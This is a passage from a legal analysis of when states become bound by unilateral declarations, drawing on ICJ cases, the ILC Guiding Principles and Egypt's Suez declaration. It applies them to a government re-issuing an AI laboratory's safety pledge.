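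Franck also showed how far the rule might reach. President Nixon had assured the president of South Vietnam that the United States would "react vigorously" to a new North Vietnamese offensive. Franck concluded that this assurance was legally binding under the Court's 1974 reasoning, even though Congress had since acted to stop Nixon's successor from honouring it. Many governments would be alarmed to find that such loose terms had bound them, and some will presumably add disclaimers to their declarations. Rubin (1977), in *The International Legal Effects of Unilateral Declarations*, observed that statesmen could be expected to consult the Court's formulation when considering a declaration.

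The evidence on France's intentions is mixed. France had refused to give the assurance in 1973, denied that any rule required it to stop, ignored the interim measures and stayed away from the Court, which suggests that it did not want to take on a legal duty. But it sent its announcement to both applicants through diplomatic channels during the lawsuit, and its embassy said it hoped New Zealand would "take it into consideration". France plainly wanted the two governments to believe that atmospheric testing was ending. It is much less certain that France also wanted to give them a legal right to hold it to this, and the Court inferred that intention more than it proved it.

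Defenders of the judgments can reply that the rule has lasted. The International Law Commission took the wording of its first principle "very directly" from the 1974 judgments, and the ICJ has returned to them in later cases. The Commission also made the rule somewhat stricter by turning the Court's remark that such declarations "may be, and often are, very specific" into a requirement that their terms be clear and specific. This later support is a good answer to the charge that the Court invented a rule nobody else accepts, but it does little to address the complaint that the Court applied the rule too generously to France.

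### What made the case easy

The Court was generous in finding France bound in 1974, but France had promised to stop one identifiable activity, which it carried out itself at a known place and which other countries could detect. On 17 June 1974 the New Zealand Embassy in Paris told France that it had good reason to believe a test had taken place the day before. A foreign government would find it much harder to establish that a state-owned laboratory had trained a model above a risk threshold, because the training happens indoors and the level of risk is a matter of judgement.

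The lawsuits also made it easier for the International Court of Justice to treat France's statements as binding. Australia and New Zealand said that fallout was reaching their territory, and they had repeatedly asked for an assurance that the atmospheric tests would end. The Court could compare France's statements with that request and presume that they referred to the tests in dispute. A government that reissued an AI safety pledge would probably do so with no case pending and no particular state demanding the promise, so a court would have less reason to read the pledge as an answer to anyone.

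Above all, the President had said that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last, with no thresholds, exceptions or reference to future assessments. If he had made the end of testing conditional on France judging the risks to be intolerable, the Court could hardly have told Australia and New Zealand that they already had what they wanted.

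## How courts decide whether a state meant to be bound

In 1974 the International Court of Justice found an intention to be bound in French statements that contained no words of commitment. Under that approach, a state that re-issued a lab's safety pledge would struggle to argue that it was only policy. But the Court has since found no legal obligation in statements by a revolutionary junta, a head of state, and several Chilean presidents and ministers. It has been much readier to hold states to promises made in court.

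### How the Guiding Principles came about

Discussions of intention usually start with the International Law Commission's Guiding Principles, which took ten years to produce. The Commission proposed the topic in 1996 and the next year appointed Víctor Rodríguez Cedeño as special rapporteur, the member who researches a subject and drafts proposals for the others. He wrote nine reports between 1998 and 2006. The early ones contained draft articles on questions such as who could speak for a state and what would make a declaration invalid. The eighth, in 2005, examined 11 real examples instead.

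Even then, the members disagreed about whether general rules were possible. The International Law Commission's *Unilateral Acts of States* reports that some thought such acts too varied for any single theory. Others replied that a state's ability to bind itself in this way could no longer be disputed, and that governments needed to know when they were doing so, to avoid "surprises". One member wanted to keep states "free to make political statements at any time" without fear of taking on legal commitments. The *Ninth report on unilateral acts of States* (Rodríguez Cedeño, 2006) identifies him as Alain Pellet, who chaired the Commission's working group on the topic.

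Some governments doubted that the project was worthwhile. In the General Assembly's legal committee in 2005, the United Kingdom repeated its view that the Commission should set the topic aside. Rodríguez Cedeño reported that the United States thought unilateral acts were unsuitable for codification because they were difficult to define. Other delegations wanted the Commission to finish quickly with some general conclusions, and it did. Rodríguez Cedeño proposed eleven principles in 2006, a working group revised them, and the Commission adopted ten on 4 August.

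The test of intention was a way to meet Pellet's concern. If a state is bound only when it means to be, its ministers can go on announcing plans and hopes. But as members pointed out in the 2005 debate, people may be able to identify a binding declaration only after somebody has examined the words and the circumstances. The International Law Commission (2006) wanted states to be able to judge "with reasonable certainty" whether their behaviour might bind them. The principles do not fully achieve this, because they list the kinds of evidence that count but not the weight of each.

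The Guiding Principles are not a treaty. According to the International Law Commission, the General Assembly "took note" of them on 4 December 2006 and commended their dissemination, but this falls well short of adopting them as a statement of the law. A state that wanted to enforce a promise would do better to rely first on the judgments of the International Court of Justice and use the principles as a summary. The principles on intention carry more weight than their status suggests because the Commission drew them largely from those judgments.

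### Where to look for intention

Courts look for a will to be bound in what a state declares, not in what its president privately thought. Principle 1 covers declarations that a state makes publicly and that show this will. Publicity is some evidence of the will to be bound, and the International Law Commission considered it an important indication in the cases of Egypt's 1957 declaration on the Suez Canal and Jordan's waiver of its claims to the West Bank. Publicity is not essential, though. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a diplomatic note about sovereignty over the Los Monjes archipelago. The Commission did not regard the note as an exception to the principle, because it concerned only those two countries. A safety pledge is meant for everyone, so a government that disclosed its promise privately to one ally would give other states little to rely on.

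Under Principle 3, the interpreter also considers how other states reacted. This is in slight tension with the 1974 judgments, in which the Court held that no reply was necessary and did not accept Australia's view that France had promised nothing. The two can be reconciled if reactions are evidence of whether a state meant to be bound, but are not required for its declaration to bind it. If several foreign ministries publicly welcomed a government's "legal undertaking" on AI thresholds and the government did not correct them, it would be harder for the government to claim later that it was only describing its plans. If the ministries had instead treated the announcement as domestic technology policy and said nothing, their silence would support the government's claim.

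Under Principle 5, a declaration can be oral or written. Written ones are more common, but the International Law Commission found that states quite often commit themselves orally. Form still matters as evidence, and in the 2005 debate members remarked that it was often the only clue to the intention behind an act. A signed note that an ambassador delivers to a foreign ministry looks more like a commitment than an answer in an interview, even if the words are identical.

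Under Principle 6, a state can address its promise to particular states, to the whole world or to other bodies. Switzerland, for example, addressed declarations on tax exemptions and other privileges to the United Nations and its staff. This range helps anyone who wants to enforce a safety pledge, since such a pledge would rarely name a particular country. But the interpreter must be more cautious when a declaration has no particular addressee. That warning comes from a dispute over an African border.

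### Statements that created no obligation

In April 1975 Mali's head of state gave an interview to Agence France-Presse. Mali had fought a short war with Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, over their frontier, and the Organization of African Unity had set up a commission to mediate. The head of state said that Mali could not justify fighting for a scrap of territory 150 kilometres long. He added that even if the commission decided that the frontier ran through Bamako, the Malian capital, "my Government will comply with the decision".

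This looks like a clear promise by the highest authority in the country. Burkina Faso argued that the remark made the commission's proposals binding on Mali, although the commission itself could not bind anyone. Mali answered that it was "a witticism of the kind regularly uttered at press conferences". A chamber of the International Court of Justice (1986) rejected Burkina Faso's argument, but for a different reason.

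In paragraph 39 the chamber held that everything depended on the state's intention, and that it had a duty to show "even greater caution" with a declaration that had no particular recipient. In paragraph 40 it distinguished the case of France, which could hardly have negotiated an agreement with Australia and New Zealand without weakening its claim that the tests were lawful. A unilateral declaration was therefore the only way France could express an intention to be bound. Nothing had prevented Mali and Burkina Faso from signing an ordinary agreement to accept the commission's conclusions. Since they had not, the chamber saw no reason to give the interview the same effect as France's declaration.

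This reasoning could defeat most attempts to enforce an AI safety pledge. A government that owns a laboratory can usually negotiate an agreement with other countries if it wants to be bound, so a court may ask why it issued a press release instead. The government's opponents could reply that its position resembles France's, because negotiating over its own training runs may appear to concede that other countries have a say in them. They could add that hardly any unilateral promise would survive if the mere possibility of a treaty were enough to defeat it. The chamber did not go that far. The presidents of the two neighbours in that case had already agreed to mediation, so an agreement to accept the result would have been an obvious next step.

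The International Court of Justice had dealt with a different kind of promise six months earlier, in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*. In July 1979, before it was installed in Managua, Nicaragua's revolutionary junta wrote to the Secretary-General of the Organization of American States. It enclosed a "Plan to secure peace", expressed its intention to respect human rights, and invited the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to visit. It also planned to hold free elections. In 1985 the US Congress accused Nicaragua of breaking its "solemn commitments" and linked American support for the contra rebels to the alleged breaches.

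In paragraph 261 the Court found nothing in the documents from which to infer a legal undertaking. It described the plan for elections as an "essentially political pledge". The junta had made it both to the organization and to the people of Nicaragua, who were to be its first beneficiaries. The junta had also made clear that Nicaraguans themselves would decide their country's domestic policy. The Court added that even if the pledge had been legally binding, the United States could not insist on its fulfilment, because the junta had not made it directly to the United States.

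The Court saw nothing to stop a state from binding itself internationally on a domestic question such as how it holds elections. By the same reasoning, a government could make a binding promise about which AI models it trains on its own territory. But a safety pledge that a president presents as protection for the nation's own citizens would look rather like the junta's plan. A court could conclude that it was a promise to voters, even though foreigners might also benefit from it.

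Bolivia presented the longest list of statements. It had lost its coast to Chile in a nineteenth-century war, and it asked the International Court of Justice to declare that Chile was obliged to negotiate over access to the Pacific. Bolivia quoted a century of Chilean declarations and relied partly on the Guiding Principles for the requirements of a binding declaration. The Court's judgment in *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018) recounts many of these declarations. In 1921 Chile's delegate told the League of Nations that Bolivia could seek satisfaction through direct negotiations and that "Chile has never closed that door to Bolivia". In 1951 President Videla said his government's policy was to be willing "to give an ear to any Bolivian proposal". In 1975 President Pinochet spoke of an "unchanging purpose" of studying Bolivia's difficulties in friendly negotiations with that country.

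Bolivia argued that these declarations, singly or together, committed Chile to negotiate. The International Court of Justice (2018) disagreed, concluding that the wording did not suggest that Chile had undertaken a legal obligation and that there was no evidence that it intended to assume one. The court reached this conclusion even though Chile had made such statements repeatedly, the speakers included presidents and foreign ministers, and most of the statements were clearly addressed to Bolivia.

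The Court read the two countries' joint documents in a similar way. In 1975 their presidents signed a declaration at Charaña agreeing "to continue the dialogue" on vital issues, including Bolivia's landlocked situation. Although Chile printed the declaration in its foreign ministry's treaty series, the Court thought that its talk of an "atmosphere of fraternity and cordiality" marked it as a political document. *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Daudet* disagrees with the overall result but acknowledges how hard it was to separate legal acts in the record from "mere political or diplomatic representations".

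### Promises made in court

Courts have been far less demanding with statements a state makes to the judges themselves. In September 2023 Azerbaijan launched a military operation in Nagorno-Karabakh, and more than 100,000 ethnic Armenians fled to Armenia. Armenia, which already had a case against Azerbaijan under the convention on racial discrimination, asked for emergency orders. At a hearing on 12 October, Azerbaijan's agent, its appointed representative in the case, read out a list of undertakings. Azerbaijan would "do all in its power" to ensure the residents' security and their right to leave and return safely. It would also protect the property of those who had left, preserve cultural monuments and identity documents, and facilitate visits by the Red Cross and the UN.

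In *Application of the CERD* (2023, para. 62), the International Court of Justice held that Azerbaijan's undertakings were binding. It cited the 1974 judgments for the rule and noted that Azerbaijan's agent had spoken publicly before the Court, in detail, and about the situation in dispute. It did not look for any other sign that Azerbaijan intended to be bound. Azerbaijan argued that the undertakings made an order unnecessary, but the Court thought they reduced the danger without removing it. It therefore ordered measures and, by thirteen votes to two, told Azerbaijan to report within eight weeks on how it was carrying out both the order and the undertakings.

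The Court had taken the same approach in 2014 in a case between Timor-Leste and Australia. Australian agents had seized papers from the office of a lawyer advising Timor-Leste in an arbitration against Australia. Australia's attorney-general gave the Court a written undertaking that the government would not use the papers in that dispute. The Court accepted that Australia was bound and held that once a state has made such a commitment, "its good faith in complying with that commitment is to be presumed". It still ordered Australia to keep the papers sealed, partly because the undertaking allowed their use for national security. A government that owned an AI laboratory would very likely want the same national security exception.

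Ecuador avoided a court order in a case brought by Mexico by giving an undertaking. In April 2024 Ecuadorian police forced their way into the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice-president of Ecuador. Mexico asked the Court to order emergency protection for its premises and archives. Ecuador's agent assured the judges that his government would protect both and would let Mexico clear the buildings. In May the Court treated these assurances as binding, found no urgency and declined to order the protection Mexico had requested.

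A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel went further in 1999, because the promise at issue had begun as domestic policy. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the government retaliate against foreign trade practices it considers unfair. WTO members must use the organization's dispute procedure before deciding that another member has broken WTO rules, and the European Communities complained that Section 301 let US officials decide too early. The panel agreed that the statute's wording, taken alone, seriously breached this requirement.

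The United States nevertheless won. In 1994 the administration had sent Congress a statement, which Congress approved, saying that it would base its decisions on the WTO's findings. American representatives repeated this assurance to the panel. The panel warned against lightly giving legal effect to a state's unilateral statements, but it accepted the American ones because the representatives had made them deliberately and for the record, and had every opportunity to retract them. If the United States abandoned the assurance, the ruling in its favour would lose its basis.

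This is the best precedent for turning an internal policy into an international commitment, but a treaty already required the United States to wait for the WTO's findings. Its assurance only explained how officials would use the discretion the statute gave them. A re-issued AI pledge would have no such treaty behind it, so the government's words would have to create the whole obligation.

### What separates the two groups

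The speaker's rank does not explain the results. Mali's head of state and Chile's presidents had the authority to bind their countries, yet the Court held neither country to what they said, and it did hold Azerbaijan to the words of a litigation agent. Vagueness does not explain the results either. Azerbaijan's "all in its power" is a fairly vague standard, and the Malian remark about Bamako was, if anything, more definite.

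The wording matters more, but the occasion seems to matter most. Azerbaijan's agent repeatedly used the verb "undertakes", whereas the Chilean statements mostly expressed willingness or described a policy. Each state that spoke in court was answering a specific complaint from another state and wanted the judges to respond by making a milder order or none. It would make little sense to offer a promise for that purpose and then claim that it had no legal effect. When Mali's head of state gave his interview, nobody was about to make a decision based on what he said.

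The French statements of 1974 fall between the two groups because France made them outside the courtroom but while two states were suing it. If the occasion of a statement matters as much as the later cases suggest, the lawsuit was probably a bigger reason France was bound than the wording of its statements.

Promises to a court call for caution as a guide to other declarations, because judges have a special reason to enforce them. They could not otherwise rely on a party's assurances when deciding what to order. A state can also bind itself outside litigation, and the 1974 judgments expressly rejected any requirement of negotiations or a reply. But the later cases suggest that a government speaking to the public at large, with no claim to answer and nothing to gain legally, is unlikely to be bound unless its language is unusually explicit.

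### Estoppel

A state that cannot prove that another state intended to be bound may still be able to invoke estoppel if it relied on that state's clear representation to its detriment. In 1984 the International Court of Justice said the relying state must have been led "detrimentally to change position or suffer some prejudice", and the International Law Commission later quoted those words in its commentary.

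Suppose a country is about to require independent tests of every frontier model sold on its market. A foreign government that owns an AI laboratory assures the country that the laboratory will never release a model above the published thresholds, so the country drops its plan. Two years later the laboratory releases such a model, and the country has no testers of its own. The country could argue that the government can't go back on its assurance, whether or not it meant to make a legal promise.

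A unilateral declaration binds a state from the moment it is made, whereas estoppel protects only a state that then relied on the representation. A country that had carried on with its own tests throughout could not invoke estoppel. Estoppel is therefore narrower, but the claimant does not need to show that the other government meant to be bound.

Estoppel is still difficult to establish. Bolivia also argued it against Chile and lost. The Court accepted that Chile had repeatedly said it was willing to negotiate, but Chile had not represented that it was obliged to. Bolivia also had not shown that it had changed its position to its own detriment or to Chile's advantage. The Court refused to recognize a general rule that one state's legitimate expectations could by themselves create an obligation for another. A country that had merely felt reassured by a safety pledge would have no claim.

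### When the re-issue is a domestic order

A government that took over a laboratory and wanted to keep the laboratory's pledge would probably start with a domestic measure. In the United States, the president might sign an executive order, which is an instruction to federal officials, or an agency might publish a policy for the laboratory's staff. The government could repeat the pledge's thresholds word for word in that document and state that it "will not deploy" a model that exceeds them. This would be a public promise by the state, quite possibly signed by the president.

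But such a document is an instruction to the government's own officials. American executive orders also commonly end with a clause stating that they create no rights enforceable against the United States. That clause is aimed mainly at litigants in domestic courts and would not settle the international question, but it would hardly suggest that the government intended to give other states a legal claim. A court could treat the order much as the International Court of Justice treated the Nicaraguan junta's plan, as a programme of government meant first for the country's own people.

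A declaration can still bind a state internationally if it is made in a domestic document. President Truman's 1945 proclamation on the continental shelf was an American presidential document, yet the International Law Commission regarded it as addressed to the entire international community. But Truman was claiming rights for the United States, and other countries had to take notice because the claim affected them. An order that restrains only the government's own laboratory is not obviously addressed to anyone abroad.

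Sending the order to other governments would help, though perhaps less than expected. Delivery can turn a domestic text into an international communication, but it can't create a commitment that the text doesn't contain. Chile once handed Bolivia a memorandum that was not formally addressed to it. The International Court of Justice held that the memorandum could no longer be considered purely internal, but that it still created no obligation because it only repeated earlier statements of willingness.

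The government would therefore need to add words addressed to other states. "The United States undertakes towards all other states that it will not deploy a model above these thresholds" shows an intention to be bound much more clearly than "It is the policy of the United States not to deploy such models." A diplomatic note containing that first sentence would be better evidence than a post on an agency's website. The note would be even stronger evidence if it answered a request, for example from a country that had threatened to ban the laboratory's models and agreed to hold off once it received the assurance. Agreeing to let an international court or outside inspectors examine compliance would also be persuasive, since a government has little reason to accept such scrutiny if it is only stating what it intends to do.

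The case is harder if the president signs an executive order and, some weeks later, the foreign minister tells the UN General Assembly in looser terms that the country "has committed itself" to the thresholds. Under the 1974 approach, a court could read the order and the speech together as a promise to the world. After the Malian and Chilean cases, it would probably want something more, such as an earlier demand from another state, or evidence that the government knew others were treating the speech as a legal assurance and chose not to correct them.

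## The closest precedents: the nationalized Suez Canal and pledges of restraint on weapons

In April 1957 Egypt did much of what a government would need to do to make a re-issued pledge binding. It had nationalized the Suez Canal Company, on whose business world trade depended, and it then published, in its own name and for all other countries, the terms on which it would run the canal. Governments' promises of restraint with weapons are closer in subject to a promise about dangerous AI models, but they are less explicit. No court has decided whether Egypt's declaration or any of the weapons pledges described below is binding, so we have to judge their legal status from the texts and from what governments did afterwards.

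### How Egypt came to make its declaration

On 26 July 1956 Egypt nationalized the Universal Suez Maritime Canal Company, which had operated the canal under a concession, and put a new Suez Canal Authority in charge of running it. In October the UN Security Council unanimously adopted six requirements for any settlement, and Egypt agreed to them. Among other things, ships had to be able to pass freely and without discrimination, the canal had to be kept separate from any country's politics, and Egypt and the canal's users had to agree on how to set tolls. Israel, Britain and France then attacked Egypt, and the canal was closed until a UN team cleared it.

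On 26 March 1957, the Egyptian foreign minister, Mahmoud Fawzi, gave the American embassy a draft declaration on the canal. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Egypt to the Department of State* reproduces the draft. According to an editorial note, Fawzi explained that Egypt had chosen a unilateral text over negotiations because the canal would soon reopen and it wanted arrangements in place quickly. American officials were disappointed, and the next day they told British, French, Italian and Dutch representatives that the draft was "a unilateral statement of intention rather than an international engagement".

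At the end of March the Americans prepared a version with firmer legal wording, which survives in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Egypt*. Egypt adopted some of the proposed improvements to the arbitration procedure but left out most of the stronger language.

| Subject | Egypt's draft | American version | Final declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1888 treaty on the canal | Egypt's "unaltered policy and firm purpose" is to respect it | Egypt "will respect" it | Egypt is firmly resolved to respect it and will continue to apply it |
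| Passage, tolls and upkeep | Egypt is determined to provide them on stated terms | Egypt "undertakes" to do so | Egypt is determined to do so |
| Legal status | An "international instrument" containing obligations | An "engagement of Egypt" for the benefit of all states concerned, which they can join | An international instrument containing obligations |
| Changing the declaration | No provision | Only by agreement with the states that have joined | No provision |

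The American lawyers evidently thought that a legal promise needed a verb such as "undertakes", a defined group of beneficiaries and a limit on later changes. Egypt's final text has none of these where the lawyers wanted them. It is still the clearest example of a binding unilateral declaration made outside a courtroom, because of what Egypt wrote about its legal status and the enforcement procedures Egypt accepted.

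### What Egypt promised

On 24 April 1957, Egypt's foreign minister, Mahmoud Fawzi, sent the UN Secretary-General the final text of the *Déclaration sur le canal de Suez*. In it, Egypt reaffirmed the Constantinople Convention of 1888, which guaranteed free use of the canal, and promised uninterrupted passage for ships of all nations "within the limits of" that treaty.

Egypt made specific commitments on tolls. It would keep the rates set in its last agreement with the company, dated 28 April 1936, and would not raise them by more than 1% in any twelve months. It would have to negotiate any larger increase and, if that failed, accept arbitration. The Suez Canal Authority would pay 5% of gross receipts to the government as a royalty and put 25% into a fund for developing the canal.

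The declaration also barred the authority from giving one ship or company an advantage that it denied to others in the same position, and it gave users a way to complain. Anyone alleging discrimination or a breach of the canal's regulations would first complain to the authority. If that failed, either side could take the matter to a tribunal of three, whose majority decisions would be binding. Each side would name one member, and if they could not agree on the third, the president of the ICJ would choose. The same tribunal could hear objections to new regulations that affected the promises in the declaration.

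Egypt also promised to settle disputes about the declaration in accordance with the UN Charter. If parties to the 1888 treaty disagreed about its meaning or application and found no other solution, they could go to the ICJ. Egypt said it was ready to take the steps needed to accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. Claims for compensation over the nationalization would go to arbitration unless the parties settled them.

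Two of these promises came directly from arrangements involving the old company. One came from the 1936 toll agreement. In the other, Egypt said it would include the company's eighth and ninth programmes of works, with improvements where necessary, in its plans for maintaining and modernizing the canal.

Egypt's declaration is the closest precedent for re-issuing an AI company's pledge. Before 1956, the government and the canal company could hold each other to their toll agreement. Once Egypt had taken over the company, no independent party was left to hold it to the terms. Egypt then restated them in a declaration to the world, which other countries could invoke themselves. The similarity is incomplete because Egypt had signed the 1936 agreement and so was partly repeating its own promise, whereas no government signed the companies' pledge at Seoul.

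The takeover also explains why France was so dissatisfied. Its delegate told the Security Council that the contracts between Egypt and the company had safeguarded the canal's users and that nationalization had upset the balance. A government that takes over an AI lab creates the same problem.

### How Egypt described the legal status of its promises

Egypt stated in the last paragraph of the declaration that the text, "with the obligations therein", was an international instrument and that Egypt would deposit and register it with the UN. Fawzi repeated this in his covering letter and asked the Secretary-General to register the declaration. The Secretary-General did so the same day. Few governments have done as much to show that they meant a unilateral text to have legal force.

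The UN's registration of Egypt's declaration on the Suez Canal is weaker evidence that the declaration was binding than it might seem. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires members to register treaties and international agreements, and Egypt's declaration had no other party. An unsigned note, *Registration of the Egyptian Declaration on the Suez Canal*, explains why the UN registered it anyway. The UN Secretariat had already registered some unilateral texts, such as declarations accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction, and a General Assembly committee had understood "international agreement" broadly enough to include them. Above all, the Secretary-General relied on the registering state's view of its own document, and Egypt considered the declaration an international engagement.

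Because the UN left the decision to Egypt, registration is good evidence of Egypt's intention, but it was not a UN ruling that the declaration was binding.

The note also quotes a committee of the 1945 San Francisco conference, which drafted the Charter. The committee wanted "agreement" to include unilateral engagements "accepted by the state in whose favor" another state had made them. On that view, Egypt's declaration might have needed acceptance by the canal's users before it counted as an agreement, and several of them clearly did not accept it. The ICJ held in 1974 that a unilateral declaration can be binding without acceptance. Acceptance may still matter for registration, although the Secretary-General did not require it in Egypt's case.

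Egypt acted on one of its promises within three months. France had complained in the Security Council that Egypt's statement that it "would take" steps to accept the ICJ's jurisdiction could mean anything. On 22 July 1957, Egypt signed a declaration accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction over legal disputes under the paragraph containing that promise, provided the other state accepted it too (Fawzi, 1957). This is further evidence that Egypt meant to be bound.

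### How other states reacted

The Security Council discussed the declaration two days after Egypt issued it. At that meeting (*776th Meeting*, 1957), the American delegate objected that Egypt had not provided for organized cooperation with the canal's users. The delegate said that any American acceptance would be provisional during a trial of the system, and that American ships would keep paying tolls under protest.

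France's delegate went further, arguing that registration could not turn a unilateral act into anything else, so Egypt could amend or annul the declaration as freely as it had issued it. He also objected that the declaration provided that complaints "may" go to arbitration, when a definite undertaking would use "shall". Cuba's delegate preferred a treaty, arguing that declarations last only as long as the governments that make them.

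Delegates were just as divided at the UN Security Council's *777th Meeting* (1957), held that afternoon. Australia accepted that other countries could invoke Egypt's obligations, but only for as long as Egypt recognized them. Its delegate would have liked a firmer assurance that Egypt considered itself permanently bound. China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, asked how binding such a declaration was and how long anyone could rely on it. Sweden's delegate called the declaration "internationally binding on the Government of Egypt" and thought that Egypt had written the last paragraph to put this in legal form. Iraq and the Soviet Union agreed that it was binding. When the Council returned to the subject in May, Australia said again that registration added no legal force.

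The International Law Commission later cited these reactions as an example of other states taking note of commitments. This account simplifies a debate in which France and Australia disputed what the commitments were worth. But the critics mostly objected that Egypt could withdraw its promises or had promised too little, and few claimed that Egypt was not bound while the declaration stood. The ICJ weakened the objection about withdrawal in 1974, when it held that France could not arbitrarily reconsider its undertaking.

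The debate also bears on the ICJ's point that Mali could have signed an agreement if it had wanted to be bound. Egypt could have negotiated a treaty too, and several Council members said they would have preferred one. Yet the Commission treated Egypt's declaration as a model example, which suggests that a state can choose a unilateral declaration to act quickly or protect its sovereignty and still mean to be bound.

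Egypt's promise had a clear legal form, but its scope was still disputed. Egypt had barred Israeli ships from the canal, and in 1951 the Security Council had called on it to stop. France suspected that Egypt had included the words "within the limits of" the 1888 treaty to protect the ban. On 17 May 1957, according to COJS's *Suez Canal Crisis*, a spokesman for President Nasser announced that no ship flying the Israeli flag would pass, citing the right of self-defence and Article 10 of the treaty. Egypt was claiming that its promise of passage for all nations had never covered Israeli ships. A state that re-issued an AI pledge "within the limits of national security" could similarly claim that the pledge didn't cover its most dangerous models.

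### Where the comparison with an AI lab fails

The largest difference is that Egypt's declaration rested on a treaty. Nine powers, including Britain, France, Russia and Turkey, had signed the *Constantinople Convention, 1888*, under which the canal was to be open in war as well as in peace. Egypt accepted that it had obligations under the treaty and presented its declaration as a way of carrying them out. If Egypt had closed the canal to a British ship in 1958, Britain could have complained under the treaty without mentioning the declaration. No treaty sets risk thresholds for AI models, so a government that crossed the thresholds in a re-issued pledge would break its own declaration but perhaps no other legal obligation.

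This weakens the precedent less for the limit on toll increases, the development fund and the arbitration of complaints. The 1888 treaty dealt with passage, while these promises rested largely on Egypt's own declaration. They are also the most like an AI company's promises, since they concern how an operator runs its business. The United States was not a party to the treaty, so the declaration could give it rights it did not otherwise have.

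The users of the canal were also easy to identify. In September 1956, governments meeting in London drew up a declaration founding a Suez Canal Users' Association, which the Dutch treaty series printed as *Verklaring nopens de oprichting van een Vereniging van gebruikers van het Suezkanaal* (Tractatenblad, 1957). The International Law Commission considered that Egypt had addressed the whole international community, not just those users or the parties to the 1888 treaty, but it was clear which countries would suffer if Egypt broke its word. A shipowner who was turned away or overcharged would notice at once and could identify the broken promise. By contrast, the danger from an AI model above a risk threshold may be spread across every country.

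Egypt also needed other countries to believe it. The Australian delegate warned that without a satisfactory international agreement, investors would put their money into pipelines and large tankers and leave the canal to its owner. Egypt stood to lose traffic and capital if shippers thought it might suddenly change the rules, so it had a practical reason to accept legal obligations. A state-owned laboratory that sold its models abroad might have a similar reason, but one that worked mainly for its own country's armed forces would not.

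### The nuclear powers' assurances of 1995

Egypt's promises were about running a service. A promise not to deploy a dangerous model is closer to a promise not to use or test a weapon, and governments have usually been careful to leave themselves free to change course on weapons.

In early April 1995 the five recognized nuclear powers each made a statement about states without nuclear weapons. They timed the statements for a conference later that month that would decide whether to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have given up the right to such weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and France declared that they would not use nuclear weapons against the treaty's non-nuclear members, unless such a state, in association or alliance with a nuclear power, attacked them or their allies. China gave its assurance without this exception and used the verb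 "undertakes".

The Security Council noted the April statements with appreciation, but many of the states they were meant to reassure wanted a treaty. The conference extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely and agreed that governments should consider further steps, which might include a legally binding instrument. The mention of such an instrument suggests that some governments did not think the statements were already legally binding.

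The International Law Commission treated the statements inconsistently. In its commentary on who can speak for a state, it listed the American and Russian statements among examples of declarations that create legal obligations. In its commentary on the reactions of other states, it listed them among cases in which other states had challenged whether the "commitments" were binding, and it put that word in quotation marks. It added that the content of the statements justified the scepticism of the states without nuclear weapons. The second comment is more considered, because it addresses whether the statements were binding, while the first only illustrates which officials make such declarations.

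There is still some case for a legal obligation. The nuclear powers made their statements formally, at a high level, to countries that had given up nuclear weapons and had asked for assurances in return. The statements were at least as clear as those France gave Australia and New Zealand in 1974. A non-nuclear state could also argue that it relied on the assurances, since they were part of its reason for supporting the treaty's extension.

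Later practice points the other way. In a 2010 nuclear policy review, the United States changed its assurance. It dropped the exception for attacks in alliance with a nuclear power, but limited the assurance to states complying with their non-proliferation obligations. It also reserved the right to adjust the policy if biological weapons became a greater threat. Rewriting the assurance in a policy review suggests that the United States considered itself free to change it, although a government may amend even a legal promise in some circumstances. Nuclear powers that wanted to give assurances with undoubted legal force have been able to ratify protocols to the treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones.

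### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris in orbit. On 18 April 2022 the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, announced that the United States "commits not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing". A direct-ascent missile flies from the Earth's surface to its target without first entering orbit. The pledge did not cover weapons placed in orbit or missile tests that destroyed nothing.

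On wording alone, this is a better promise than anything France said in 1974. It uses a verb of commitment, took effect immediately and concerns one kind of act, which other countries can usually detect from the debris. A court found that France had bound itself by saying that a round of tests "would be the last", so it could also find that a state binds itself when it "commits" not to test.

But the American government presented the pledge as a first step towards an international norm of responsible behaviour in space, not as a duty it already owed to anyone. It set no procedure for disputes and did not call its announcement a legal instrument. Harris also held none of the three offices whose holders can commit a state simply because of their position. The United States therefore seems to have made a political commitment and hoped that others would copy it.

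Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea made pledges similar to the American one in 2022, and more than 30 countries had done so by the end of 2023. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the same commitment, with Russia and China voting against. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so the vote did not turn the American pledge into law.

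So much support strengthens the legal case against the United States if it ever resumes testing, though probably through customary law rather than through the American pledge itself. A country that copies a pledge makes its own promise, without accepting the first country's promise or claiming a right under it. The International Law Commission described a comparable process that followed President Truman's 1945 proclamation on the continental shelf. Other states responded with similar claims, and within 13 years the substance of the proclamation had entered a treaty. The proclamation became the starting point of new customary law. If the ban on destructive anti-satellite tests becomes custom in the same way, it will bind the United States whether or not Harris's words did. For now, it is hard to claim that it has, because of opposition from Russia and China, which have both destroyed satellites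 with missiles.

A pledge on AI thresholds could develop in the same way. If one government re-issued a company's pledge and 30 others published their own versions, a rule of customary law might eventually form. But that rule would not show that the first government intended to be bound when it re-issued the pledge.

### Moratoria on nuclear explosions

A moratorium is a promise to stop for the time being, which suggests that the state may start again. The United States carried out its last nuclear explosion in September 1992. Congress then imposed a temporary halt, and President Clinton extended it in July 1993. In 1996 the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, but the Senate refused to approve it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. The American halt has therefore rested mainly on successive presidents' decisions to continue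 it. A state that has signed a treaty must still generally not defeat its purpose before deciding whether to ratify it, but that duty comes from the signature rather than the moratorium.

Such a halt can end easily, as it did in France. President Mitterrand suspended French tests in April 1992, but in June 1995 his successor, Jacques Chirac, announced a final series. France carried out six underground explosions before stopping for good in January 1996. Many governments protested, and New Zealand went back to the ICJ, but it relied on the 1974 judgment about atmospheric tests rather than on a claim that Mitterrand's moratorium was binding.

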